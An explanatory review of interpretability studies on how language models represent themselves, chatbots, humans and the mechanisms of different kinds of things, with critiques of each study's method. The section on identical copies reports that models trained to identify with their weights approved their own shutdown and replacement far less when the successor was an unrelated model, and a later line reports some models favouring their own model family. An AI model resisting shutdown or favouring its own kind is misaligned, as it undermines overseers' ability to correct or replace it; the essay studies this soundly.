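$$\hat v=\frac{\mu_{\text{affirm}}-\mu_{\text{deny}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{affirm}}-\mu_{\text{deny}}\rVert}$$

Here μ is a group's average activation. The researchers added a multiple of this direction at every token in one layer while the model produced its ratings. The last column of the table comes from a 2023 survey of 500 people in the US, which did not ask about humans.

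| Rated | Before steering | After steering | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural objects | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – |

Before steering, the models on average rated humans highest, animals second, and everything else, including themselves, about 2. They rated themselves much like other things that aren't alive, and their ratings seem to match people's for everything except animals.

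However, the averages hide large differences between the models. Llama rated chatbots at 5.65 and the two Gemma models rated them below 1, so none of the three was close to the human rating of 2.57. For animals, only Llama agreed with people (6.23), while the Gemma models gave ratings of about 3.

The self-ratings rose partly because of how the researchers set up the steering. They considered only settings that raised a separate set of self-ratings by 2 to 7 points, and among these they favoured larger rises. The finding is therefore the change in the other ratings. Removing the effect of safety training also raised the ratings of everything except humans, by roughly half as much as steering did.

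### Is the shift centred on AI?

The researchers suggest that the models may have an "AI-centric bias", meaning that they attribute minds to things based on similarity to themselves, as people do based on similarity to humans. As evidence, they report that ratings of the model itself and of chatbots did not differ significantly in any condition (p = 0.43 before steering and 0.98 after).

The matching averages are weak evidence that the models treat themselves and chatbots alike. There were only three questions about chatbots and five about the model, and the questions differed. The averages also match partly because differences between the models cancel out. After steering, Gemma 2 2B rated itself about 0.9 points higher than chatbots, and Gemma 2 9B rated itself about 1.1 points lower.

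The models' self-ratings were slightly closer to their ratings of natural objects, such as mountains and the wind, than to their ratings of chatbots, both before and after steering. If similar ratings were enough to show grouping, the models would group themselves with natural objects at least as much as with chatbots.

After steering, the researchers' own averages put technology 4.96 points above people's ratings, natural objects 4.63, chatbots 4.38 and animals 1.29. The researchers also argue that steering pushed chatbots and technology furthest above people's ratings, but chatbots come third, and an AI-centric shift should put them first. Natural objects ended above chatbots in two of the three models. Animals rose least, as the researchers say, but they also started nearest to where everything ended up.

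A simpler explanation is that steering moves every answer towards about 7. Predicting a 7 for every question would match all six steered averages to within 0.54 points. Ratings of humans hardly changed because they were already about 7. The gap between the highest and lowest categories shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7, so the steered models distinguished less between kinds of things than the original models did.

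A general push towards agreement would have this effect, and other results in the paper fit this explanation. Steering also raised belief in all 13 supernatural items on a list. Belief in vampires, for example, rose from 0.84 to 2.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers connect this to a human tendency to see minds in unseen forces, but that doesn't explain the increased belief in the Loch Ness monster, because attributing minds to more things is no reason to believe that a particular animal exists.

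The paper includes a placebo with physical attributes, but it tests a different claim. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared two directions, one for affirming that things such as robots and animals have minds and one for refusing harmful requests. Training the model as an assistant widened the angle between them from 100° to 110°. When the researchers kept the robots and animals but replaced the mental attributes with physical ones, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed, training did not change the angle significantly. The effect of training therefore seems specific to claims about minds.

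The placebo can't show whether steering is equally specific, because the researchers did not ask the steered models about physical attributes, though this would be easy to do. If a steered model also gave a 7 when asked how well a television can swim, its ratings of chatbots' minds would mean very little.

Besides affecting opinions, steering lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, from 40.5%, on HI-ToM, a test of reasoning about who knows what in a story. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models' ability to reason about minds is unaffected.

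### Talking to a human or an AI

Metzgar tested whether a model talks differently to other AI systems than to people. Two copies of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat talked to each other for five turns about one of 40 topics. Metzgar told one copy that its partner was a human, such as Gregory or Rebecca, or an AI, such as ChatGPT or GPT-4. The partner was always the same model, so any difference in how the first copy wrote had to come from the label. In a control condition, "a human" or "an AI" was only a code word for the session.

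Across 2,000 conversations, 17 of 23 measures of style and quality differed between the two labels. The model asked supposed humans more questions and used more filler words and more phrases about mental states with them. It was more polite to supposed AIs. None of the 23 measures differed in the control condition, so the words alone did not cause the effect.

The model was not simply copying how people behave. Metzgar had also recorded 23 people in conversation with partners labelled as human or AI, and only 4 of the 23 measures differed between the two labels. People used more phrases about mental states with supposed AIs, while the model used fewer.

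Metzgar then fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict from the activations which label the model had received. She recorded the activations just before the model responded, and used 80% of the conversations for fitting and the rest for testing. The probe at the best layer was 79.5% accurate, compared with 55.0% at the best layer in the control condition, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

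The probe may have detected the style of the conversation rather than the partner's identity. The model wrote more casually to supposed humans, and its earlier messages remained in its context when it responded. A probe for casual writing would therefore do well here and fail in the control condition, where the style didn't differ. Giving the model the same scripted conversation under both labels would help separate the two explanations.

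The direction the probe finds affects what the model writes. Metzgar added it at the 15 layers where the probes were most accurate, pushing towards "human" in some runs and towards "AI" in others, while the model answered 60 questions. Of 21 measures of style, 13 differed between the two pushes. When a user asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, for example, the push towards "human" produced an answer full of giggles and blushes, while the push towards "AI" produced a plain numbered list much like the unsteered answer. Metzgar reports no comparison with random directions, which weakens this evidence.

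### What the partner direction contains

A direction that separates human from AI partners could reflect many things, including names, politeness and beliefs about minds. To narrow this down, Metzgar wrote 40 prompts about humans and 40 about AIs for each of ten mental topics, such as emotions, attention and intentions. For each topic, the difference between the activations for the two sets gives a direction. She then used cosine similarity to compare these directions with the probe's.

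All ten mental contrasts aligned with the partner direction more than either control contrast did (one biological, one between round and angular shapes). Contrasts in formality and helpfulness aligned with it no differently than the shape contrast did, so the direction is less likely to be mainly about tone. Metzgar concludes that the model's distinction between partners contains information about minds in particular.

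The prompts make it hard to tell whether a model groups other machines with itself. On the topic of emotions, the human prompt describes a person taking a deep breath to calm down, while its AI counterpart describes "executing a scheduled cooldown routine" to reduce processing intensity. The two differ in vocabulary as well as in who is acting, so a direction for technical language would separate them just as well.

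Machine vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the biological control also has it and aligned less well. That control compares cells dividing to repair a wound with subroutines replicating to repair a corrupted module. But calming down and paying attention come up in conversation far more often than wounds and cells, so the mental prompts may align better because they are closer to what the model had been talking about. A better test would keep each sentence the same and change only "a human" to "an AI".

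These experiments also don't show how the model would classify itself. It could represent ChatGPT as an AI and treat it differently from Gregory without representing ChatGPT as similar to itself.

### Ghosts and self-aware machines

Earlier work studied the model itself rather than its partners. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The paper also examined which features were active when someone asked the model about itself.

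*On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 forum post proposing research on whether models develop a stable character, reports that some of the features fitted a helpful assistant. Others represented spiritual beings, such as ghosts, souls and angels, or AI becoming self-aware. According to the post, the original researchers urged caution because it was unclear how the model used these features.

These features could easily reflect the topic of the question. People write about self-aware machines when they discuss what an AI is, and about souls when they discuss whether something has an inner life. A human reader would think of both when asked about the model's nature, without concluding that the model has a soul. If the features are part of how the model represents itself, they should be less active when the same question is about a plumber or a toaster. The post describes a failed attempt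 to reproduce the results in smaller models with publicly available autoencoders, so the features may be specific to Claude 3 Sonnet or to models of its size.

### Where the Assistant lies among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic map. The researchers had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, including consultants, pirates, whales and robots. Each character answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per character. Another model judged whether each response was in character. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over the responses to get one list of numbers for each character.

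They also averaged the activations for the *Assistant*, the character that each model plays by default. Subtracting the average of the other characters gives what they call the Assistant Axis:

$$v_{\text{axis}}=a_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}a_r$$

Here a_r is the average activation for character *r*. The axis is roughly aligned with the first principal component of the map, so the largest difference between characters is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. The order of the characters along this component was similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

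Many non-human characters are far from the Assistant, but the first component does not separate humans from everything else. In Llama, the five characters furthest along it are the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard, and hermits and bards are human. In Gemma and Qwen, the five furthest are types such as bohemians, tricksters and wanderers. The component seems closer to a scale from sober, useful characters to dramatic ones, and ghosts and sea monsters tend to be dramatic.

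Other non-human characters stand out on other components, so there is no single region for things that aren't human. The swarm, the hive and the egregore (a group mind from occult writing) are at one end of the second component in Llama and Qwen, and characters such as the teenager and the amateur are at the other. On the third component, Llama places the robot with the mathematician, the virus, the examiner and the void, opposite idealists and evangelists. Qwen places it with hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers.

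The Assistant isn't especially close to the robot on this map. The Assistant is at the edge of the first component but well inside the range of the other characters on the next nine. The generalist is among the characters with the highest cosine similarity to the Assistant in all three models, and the interpreter and synthesizer are in two. None of the top five in any model is obviously a machine. By this measure, a model's default character is more like a helpful professional than like another machine.

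There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, the activations come from what each character says, so the map partly shows which characters talk alike. A robot that gave calm, well-organised advice would probably be close to the Assistant, while one from a 1950s film would not. Second, the judge counted a response as fully in character only if the model did not mention being an AI. This rule makes sense for a pirate, but it could push machine characters away from the Assistant by setting aside the responses most like the Assistant's. Partly in-character responses had separate entries on the map, so the effect may be small.

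### Where the default character comes from

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant's resemblance to human professionals existed before instruction tuning. They took the axis from instruction-tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the models write more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly derives from helpful human characters in the training text, and that associations with being an AI come later.

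The researchers also gave each model a role close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger, steered it in the opposite direction, away from the Assistant, and asked who it was. Qwen usually claimed to be human. As an economist, for example, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to adopt non-human identities, with names such as "AccountBot" or "Echo", and Llama was about evenly split between the two. If "Assistant" simply meant "machine" to these models, we would expect all of them to claim to be human when steered away from it.

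### A mark on the model's own messages

In a conversation, a model also has to distinguish what it wrote from what others wrote. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 25 open models from 14 developers do this. They changed only the role assigned to a text, presenting it as a message from the Assistant, the user, or the system, which gives the model its general instructions.

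They describe the activation for a text in role *r* roughly as

$$h^{(r)}\approx c+\mathbf 1[r=\text{Assistant}]\,u+\varepsilon^{(r)}$$

Here *c* is the content of the text, *u* is a mark that the model adds only to its own messages, and ε is everything else. Suppose a text's activation is (4, 1.1) as a user message, (4, 0.9) as a system message and (4, 4) as an Assistant message. The first two are close together and the third is far from both, so the model has what the researchers call a *self-index*.

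Thirteen of the 25 models had the mark, and in Qwen3.8-27B it was present at all 64 layers. Only seven models recognised their own messages when asked who wrote them. All seven had the mark, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.004 if the mark and this ability were unrelated. The other six models with the mark did not recognise their own messages.

The researchers also edited the mark directly in six of the models that recognised their own messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant's version of a text differed most from the user's. They then gave an Assistant message the user's values along these directions and left everything else unchanged. The models almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own. The reverse edit made them claim messages from the user, although the size of this effect varied widely. Editing random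 directions had much less effect, which is good evidence that the models use the mark.

A guessing game tested whether the mark affects a model's behavior when nobody asks about authorship. A message announces that whoever wrote it has chosen a secret number. The model should invite the user to guess if the model wrote the message, and should guess if the user wrote it. Several models could not play reliably even without edits. Among those that could, editing the mark often changed the model's role, and never in the wrong direction.

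This is some of the strongest causal evidence about how a model represents itself, but it concerns the model's role in a conversation. As Li and colleagues point out, the text in the Assistant's message need not come from the model. A human novelist's paragraph placed there would also get the mark. User messages written by another chatbot would presumably lack it, as a person's would. The self-index therefore separates the Assistant's messages from all others and doesn't distinguish other machines from people.

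### Is an identical copy "me"?

The closest relative a model can have is an exact copy. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told five open models that another deployment existed with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the responses said yes. (Hao and Ho call these the base models, meaning the models before the extra training in the study. They include models that developers had already trained as assistants.)

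They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that define what "I" refers to. One version learned that it is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Others learned that they are a goal, a set of preferences, a family of related models, or a single running process. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments. The share of responses that identified the copy as the model itself then depended on the definition:

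| What "I" refers to | Copy is "me" |
|---|---|
| Preferences | 83% |
| Goal | 80% |
| Weights | 70% |
| Family of models | 39% |
| Running process | 0% |

The figures for weights, goals and preferences are not very surprising, because the training nearly gave the models the answer. The definition for weights, for example, includes any copy of the same parameters, wherever it runs. The figure for families is lower partly because of how Hao and Ho coded the answers. When models in this group said no, they typically explained that both deployments were members of the same family, and Hao and Ho counted this as a negative answer.

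The definitions also changed decisions that the dialogues did not mention. Hao and Ho asked whether the models would approve a plan to shut them down, delete their parameters and give their work to a replacement. Before the extra training, the models approved 47% of the time when the replacement was an identical copy and 58% when it was an unrelated model, so they showed no preference for their own kind. After training that defined them as their weights, they approved 74% of the time for an identical copy and 18% for an unrelated model.

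A model can say that a copy is not "me" and still treat it as the same kind of thing, just as identical twins know they are alike but would deny being each other. The original models were somewhat more willing to approve a copy of themselves (15%) than a copy of an unrelated model (0%) when neither was needed. It took only 1,200 short dialogues to change a model's answers about who counts as itself, so an assistant's usual answers may reflect what its developers taught it to say about itself more than any similarity it found between itself and other machines.

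Models' behaviour towards other AI systems is also mixed. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for models from their own family than for others, while Grok 4.3 showed less for its own. The rates varied widely between settings.

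## Do the similarities follow how things work, or only what kind of thing they are?

The human body regulates its temperature much as a thermostat regulates a room's. The brain compares body temperature with a normal value of about 37°C, and the body shivers or sweats to reduce the difference. A thermostat is a device and a body is alive, but both use *negative feedback*, which means they counteract departures from a target.

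Negative feedback is therefore one computation that things of different kinds can share. Finding short paths can be another. Ants leave a scent trail on their way back from food. Ants on a short path complete more trips, so its scent builds up faster and attracts more ants. Some routing programs, which choose paths for data through a network, send out test messages and raise the score of every connection that delivers them quickly. Natural selection and genetic algorithms are a third example. In nature, organisms vary, some leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit what made their parents successful. A genetic algorithm does this with candidate solutions to a problem, such as antenna shapes, by keeping the best ones and copying them with small random changes.

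Whether two things share a computation depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Ants and ordinary routers both have to find short paths, but ants follow scent trails, while many routers exchange tables of distances with their neighbours and calculate the shortest path. Anyone testing a model has to decide beforehand whether solving the same problem by different methods counts as sharing a computation, because a loose enough definition would connect almost any two things.

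Psychologists make a related distinction between *role-governed* categories, whose members play the same part in a relationship, and *schema-governed* categories, whose members are instances of the same whole system (Kessler, Proske and colleagues, 2023, *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models*). The thermometer in a thermostat and the temperature-sensitive nerves in skin share a role because both are sensors. The thermostat and the body as wholes fit the same schema.

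### Why most comparisons can't decide

Comparing two programs has the same problem as the disputed AI-centric shift, because they usually resemble each other in kind, vocabulary and computation all at once. A useful test needs pairs from every cell of this table:

| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind | two routing programs | a routing program and a word processor |
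| Different kinds | an ant colony and a routing program | a dog and a word processor |

The bottom row is the most informative because both cells pair things of different kinds. If the ant colony and the routing program are closer together than the dog and the word processor, kind can't explain the difference.

### Holding kind constant

*Partial RSA* extends this comparison to a whole table of distances. Suppose a model's activations gave the following invented distances between an ant colony, a dog, a router (meaning its software) and a word processor. The "kind" column is 0 for a pair of living things or a pair of software programs, and 1 otherwise. The "computation" column is 0 only for the pair of ant colony and router. Ranks are in brackets, and tied entries share the average of their ranks.

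| Pair | Distance | Kind | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony, dog | 0.30 (1) | 0 (1.5) | 1 (4) |
| Router, word processor | 0.35 (2) | 0 (1.5) | 1 (4) |
| Ant colony, router | 0.50 (3) | 1 (4.5) | 0 (1) |
| Ant colony, word processor | 0.70 (4) | 1 (4.5) | 1 (4) |
| Dog, router | 0.75 (5) | 1 (4.5) | 1 (4) |
| Dog, word processor | 0.80 (6) | 1 (4.5) | 1 (4) |

The ranks in every column average 3.5. To correlate two columns, one subtracts 3.5 from each rank, multiplies the results pair by pair and adds them up, then divides by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares. With M for the model's distances, K for kind and C for computation, this gives

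$$\rho_{MK}=\frac{12}{\sqrt{17.5\times 12}}\approx 0.83,\qquad \rho_{MC}=\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{17.5\times 7.5}}\approx 0.13,\qquad \rho_{KC}=\frac{-3}{\sqrt{12\times 7.5}}\approx -0.32$$

On these figures, the model seems to follow kind and almost ignore computation. But the correlation with computation is low mainly because the two same-kind pairs are closer than the ant colony and the router. The partial correlation removes what kind can predict from both of the other columns:

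$$\rho_{MC\cdot K}=\frac{\rho_{MC}-\rho_{MK}\,\rho_{KC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MK}^2)(1-\rho_{KC}^2)}}=\frac{0.131+0.828\times 0.316}{\sqrt{0.314\times 0.900}}\approx 0.74$$

It rises to 0.74 because the ant colony and the router are the closest of the four pairs that mix different kinds of thing. Kind alone predicts an average rank of 4.5 for those four pairs, but this pair ranks third.

Six pairs are too few to prove anything, however. Swapping the ant colony with the dog, or the router with the word processor, would not change any of the kinds. These swaps allow four assignments of the names, so a pair chosen in advance would be the closest of the four cross-kind pairs by chance a quarter of the time. The partial correlation also controls only for kind. Ant colonies and routers both have "paths" and "traffic", and a model that relied on this vocabulary would get the same 0.74.

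Researchers have used this kind of control on language models, but for tasks rather than entities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether tasks from the same cognitive domain use the same neurons. Such tasks also tend to have similar wording, so the researchers predicted the neuron overlap for each pair of tasks from both whether they share a domain and how similar their prompts are. The effect of domain persisted with each of four measures of prompt similarity, one of which came from the model's own input vectors. The researchers tested the effect's significance by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times. The same analysis would work for names of things, with "same computation" in place of "same domain" and added terms for kind and vocabulary.

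### People often sort by topic

Psychologists have run the crossed experiment on people using the Ambiguous Card Sorting Task, in which every card describes a phenomenon with both a subject area, such as biology or economics, and a causal structure, such as negative feedback or a chain of causes. Goldwater and Gentner's *Analogy and Explanation in Learning Causal System Categories* gives the example of population growth and melting polar ice. Both involve *positive feedback*, in which a change leads to more of the same. A larger population has more children, and a smaller ice cap reflects less sunlight, which melts more ice. Participants start with a few example cards, but *Spatial analogies pervade complex relational reasoning* explains that these leave open which categories to use.

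Rottman, Gentner and Goldwater (2012), in *Causal Systems Categories*, gave such cards to college students. Novices in the physical sciences sorted mainly by subject area, while students with more expertise relied more on causal structure. According to Kessler and colleagues' summary, the experts did so even for subjects outside their own field, such as economics. Kessler and colleagues also review evidence that people recall past cases mostly by surface similarity, but when shown a case with the same structure, they judge it to be the better match.

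If most writers group things by topic, a language model trained on their text could also do so by default but still group things by mechanism when a prompt calls for it. A test that uses only names in neutral sentences could miss the grouping by mechanism.

### Water, war and professions

No published study seems to have crossed computation with kind in a model's activations for animals, institutions and software. The closest work is on analogies between distant subjects. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B arranges words for water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", in the same way as temperatures in degrees. For each concept they used 72 pairs of texts, one featuring the concept and one not, and subtracted the average activation for the second group from that for the first. They then computed *moves*, the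 differences between two concepts within a subject:

$$m_{x\to y}=v_y-v_x$$

The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1°C to 100°C. Cowley and colleagues applied RSA to moves like these instead of to things. They measured how similar each water move is to every other water move, did the same for the temperature moves, and correlated the two tables of similarities.

The correlation was 0.62. Randomly reassigning the water words to temperatures still gave an average correlation of 0.31, because two moves that share an endpoint are similar whatever the words mean. Only 5% of the reassignments exceeded 0.41. Yet a water move and its matching temperature move pointed in almost unrelated directions (average cosine 0.07). "Boiling water" and 100°C shared none of their 20 strongest sparse autoencoder features.

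Two subjects can therefore correspond without being close together. If this also happens with mechanisms, "ant colony" could be far from "routing program" even though the differences between their parts correspond. The difference between "ant" and "scent trail" would relate to other differences within the colony much as the difference between "message" and "routing table" relates to others within the network. A table of distances between names would not show this correspondence. Cowley and colleagues found something like this when they compared the concepts instead of the differences between them. The match between water and temperature remained, but in Gemma two of three other matches disappeared.

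Those three matches were the metaphors "argument is war", "importance is size" and "ideas are food". In "argument is war", for example, "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "retreat" to "back down". The texts used to compute the activations contained only the literal meanings, so none of them described attacking an argument. The arrangements for war and argument matched better than chance at all four layers tested, as did those for size and importance. Both results also held in two models with about 32 billion parameters. The match between food and ideas was fragile, and at one layer in Gemma, removing a single weak pair made it no longer significant.

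Simpler explanations could account for part of this. Size and importance are both scales from little to much, so their arrangements might match even without the metaphor's influence. Comparing size with temperature would help check this. In the other two metaphors, nearly all the pairs match an action with an action or a thing with a thing, such as "defend" with "justify" and "weapon" with "evidence". A model that only separated actions from things would produce some agreement, and randomly reassigning the pairs would remove that agreement. Reassigning actions only among actions would be a fairer baseline.

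Cowley and colleagues also tested functional roles directly. They compared six corresponding roles across five professions. For example, the doctor, patient and clinic in medicine correspond to the lawyer, client and law firm in law. In Gemma, at the layer the researchers report in detail, the arrangements of these roles matched better than chance for only two of the ten pairs of professions. The researchers suggest that the professions are too similar for the method to work.

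A simpler measure gave a different result. For all ten pairs, corresponding moves, such as doctor to clinic and lawyer to law firm, pointed in more similar directions than expected by chance. But doctors and lawyers are people, and clinics and law firms are places. Because each role matches one kind of thing, the result can't show that the model represents what each of them does. A better set would include roles that different kinds of thing can fill, such as the sensor in a feedback system, which can be a nerve, a thermometer or a statistics office.

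Cowley and colleagues steered the models with each concept's direction to check whether the concept then appeared in the output. They did not test whether the models use the match between two arrangements, and they acknowledge that this remains open.

### Carrying a relation from one pair to another

There is causal evidence for simpler relations. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, gave three models prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and couldn't find the answer without the first pair. Replacing the first pair with one from an analogy the model had solved fixed 32% to 38% of the errors. For the remaining errors, they copied the activation of the second name, here "Jane Austen", into the position of "as", which fixed another 26% to 38%. The models seem to extract a relation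 from one pair and apply it to another, though the second range comes from the best combination of layers and may be too high.

This doesn't compare different kinds of thing, because *Persuasion* and *1984* are both novels and both answers are people. Lee and colleagues' other experiment comes closer. Each item has a source story, an analogous story with few words in common, and a distractor that shares many of the source's nouns but not its structure. A linear probe distinguished the source's pairing with the analogous story from its pairing with the distractor, with 82.9% average accuracy in layers 20 to 30. However, a probe could also succeed by detecting repeated nouns, because the distractor shares more nouns with the source than the analogous story does.

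Their second measure is harder to explain in that way. Two tokens from different stories count as a mutual match if each is the other's most similar token by cosine. For stories of *m* and *n* tokens, the score is

$$\text{MAS}=\frac{\text{number of mutual matches}}{\min(m,n)}$$

If stories of eight and ten tokens have four mutual matches, the score is 0.5. When a model chose the right story, the analogous story scored higher than the distractor, even though shared nouns should raise the distractor's score, and in one example "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose wrongly, the distractor scored higher at most layers. So a model can align a building with an organ by the roles they play in two situations, at least when the prompt asks for an analogy. But the result is a correlation, and the models might have recognised the analogy in some other way and formed the alignment afterwards.

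*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) replaces names with invented markers that have no usual associations, so a model can learn which ones correspond only from the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, corresponding markers became more aligned in layers closer to the output. This suggests that correspondence can come from relations stated in the context. But the markers don't stand for anything in particular, so the experiment can't show whether the model would overlook a difference in kind.

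Roles and relations can also have only a weak influence on similarity. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compared sentences that assign the same roles to their participants with sentences that reverse them. People's similarity ratings reflected these roles more than the models' activations did, and in some comparisons the models represented sentences with opposite roles as more alike than sentences with the same roles. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) found relational organisation within a domain in three models, but almost no interaction across domains (about 1% at most). The strength of this organisation depended heavily on shared words.

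### Shared geometry between models

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, July 2026) compared 23 base models from six families. One experiment recorded 40 words, including "nest", "road" and "belief", in 100 Wikipedia passages each. The paper also compared how the models arrange about 300 words relative to each other. For most pairs of models, the similarity of these arrangements was above 0.7 at matching depths, on a scale from 0 to 1.

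The 40 words include natural things, artefacts and abstractions, but no animals, institutions or named programs. The labels are also rough, since "carpet" and "mechanism" both count as natural. More importantly, the study compares models with each other, and two models could agree because both arrange words by kind, both arrange them by function, or both follow the same word statistics.

The study is more useful as evidence about context. The researchers used a neutral prompt and five others, which directed the model towards a concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings, or general knowledge. Each prompt shifted different words in different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation. None of the prompts was about how a thing works. Adding one would be an easy way to test whether "ant colony" and "router" move closer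 together in that context.

### The deflationary reply

If a study found that a model represents ant colonies and routing programs as more similar than their kinds predict, the model might only have learned this from people who had already compared them. Computer scientists named genetic algorithms after genetics and one family of search methods after ant colonies, and biology textbooks often explain body temperature by describing a thermostat. A model could learn from such text to represent these pairs as similar without representing what either system does.

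A test that uses a word without context could also mistake a shared name for a similarity between two things. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), models rated "virus" as strongly ecological when the prompt referred to a computer virus but gave little context. With somewhat more context, models with 14 billion parameters switched to a technological reading.

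Words such as "target", "sensor" and "correct" occur near descriptions of many feedback systems. That alone could give the systems' names similar representations, even if the names never appear in the same text. An orderly geometry wouldn't rule out word statistics as the cause, since Nava and Wyart derived a tree from co-occurrence and cite earlier work that derives the parallelograms of word analogies from co-occurrence too.

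The reply is a strong objection to any result that relies on famous pairs, but a weaker one when the similarity comes from shared descriptions. If people use the same words for two systems because both correct errors, a model can learn from those words that both do. The important question is whether the model has learned something general enough to apply to systems that nobody has compared, described in words it hasn't encountered together.

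Older work with small networks suggests that similarities can follow how things work, but that this depends on training. In *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), a network had to match members of one family tree with members of another. It failed when the training data contained no analogies between different domains, and succeeded after the researcher added four more families with examples of such analogies. So a network may need to see some comparisons between domains before it can make new ones.

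*Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (2019) trained a network to choose among answers that differed in their relational structure. The network's internal states clustered more by relation, such as a progression, than by domain, such as colour or shape. Ordinary training produced a different pattern. Language models mostly learn by predicting text, which encourages them to track relations only when this helps predict the next word.

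Hu and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest form of the reply. The language models' arrangements resembled each other much more than they resembled those of word2vec and the similar method GloVe. Scrambling the words among the prompts also reduced the agreement between models. But a transformer can learn far richer statistics than which words appear near each other, so these controls don't show that it represents mechanisms.

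### What a decisive test would need

Testing whether the similarities follow how things work first requires pairs that people have rarely compared. The pores of a leaf close as the plant dries out, which limits further water loss, and a supermarket's stock program orders more goods when the shelves run low. Both use negative feedback, but probably few people have compared them. Researchers could check this for the Pythia models, whose training text is public, by searching that text for passages that mention both. They should also measure how many other words tend to appear with both names, and hold that number constant as well as the kind of thing.

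Invented entities are a stricter control, because the model has no information about them beyond the prompt. The prompt might describe a "velm" as an organism that drinks when its fluid becomes too salty, and "Tarnix" as a program that starts more workers when its queue becomes too long. Both counteract a change, but they are described in different words. A second version would reverse the mechanism with as few changes to the wording as possible, so that the velm loses water when its fluid becomes too salty, which makes the fluid saltier. A model that relied on vocabulary would represent the two versions of the velm as similar. If it relied on mechanism, the original velm should be closer to Tarnix than the reversed one is.

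*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) shows how to keep background knowledge out of such descriptions. It uses one causal structure, two causes with a common effect, in stories about weather, economics and society, and varies the direction of each variable. For example, some participants learned that high urbanisation causes high social mobility, and others that it causes low mobility. The study examined only the models' answers, but researchers could use the same materials to study activations.

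A model may also fail to understand a description that uses invented names. *Caliper* (2026) tested five models on causal questions with nonsense variable names. Two gave much less varied answers than they did with familiar names, and the other three scored near chance. If a model can't work out what Tarnix does, we can't tell from its activations whether it groups things by what they do. Each description therefore needs a comprehension question, such as "What happens to the queue after a sudden rise?"

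A full set of entities might combine four mechanisms (negative feedback, positive feedback, a causal chain, and repeated variation and selection) with four kinds (organisms, machines, institutions and programs). Ten entities for each of the 16 combinations would give 160 entities and 12,720 pairs. Of these pairs, 2,400 would share a mechanism but not a kind, and 7,200 would share neither. People with training in several sciences should classify the mechanisms independently, using descriptions that omit the entities' names. Researchers would get a baseline by shuffling the mechanism labels within each kind, which leaves each entity's kind unchanged.

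A model could still represent how an entity works even if overall distances between activations don't show it, since complex properties can take up little of an activation. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish negative from positive feedback in organisms, then test it on programs and institutions. If it also worked there, on invented entities whose descriptions shared no vocabulary, neither the kind of entity nor familiar comparisons would explain the result well.

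Steering would test whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. Suppose Tarnix normally has 50 items in its queue, and the description leaves out how it responds to a change. The prompt reports a jump to 80 and asks for the next reading. Pushing along the negative-feedback direction should make numbers closer to 50 more likely, while pushing along random directions by the same amount should not. If the prompt instead reports a fall to 20, the same negative-feedback push should make higher numbers more likely. A direction that only promoted small numbers, or words associated with stability, could not produce both results.
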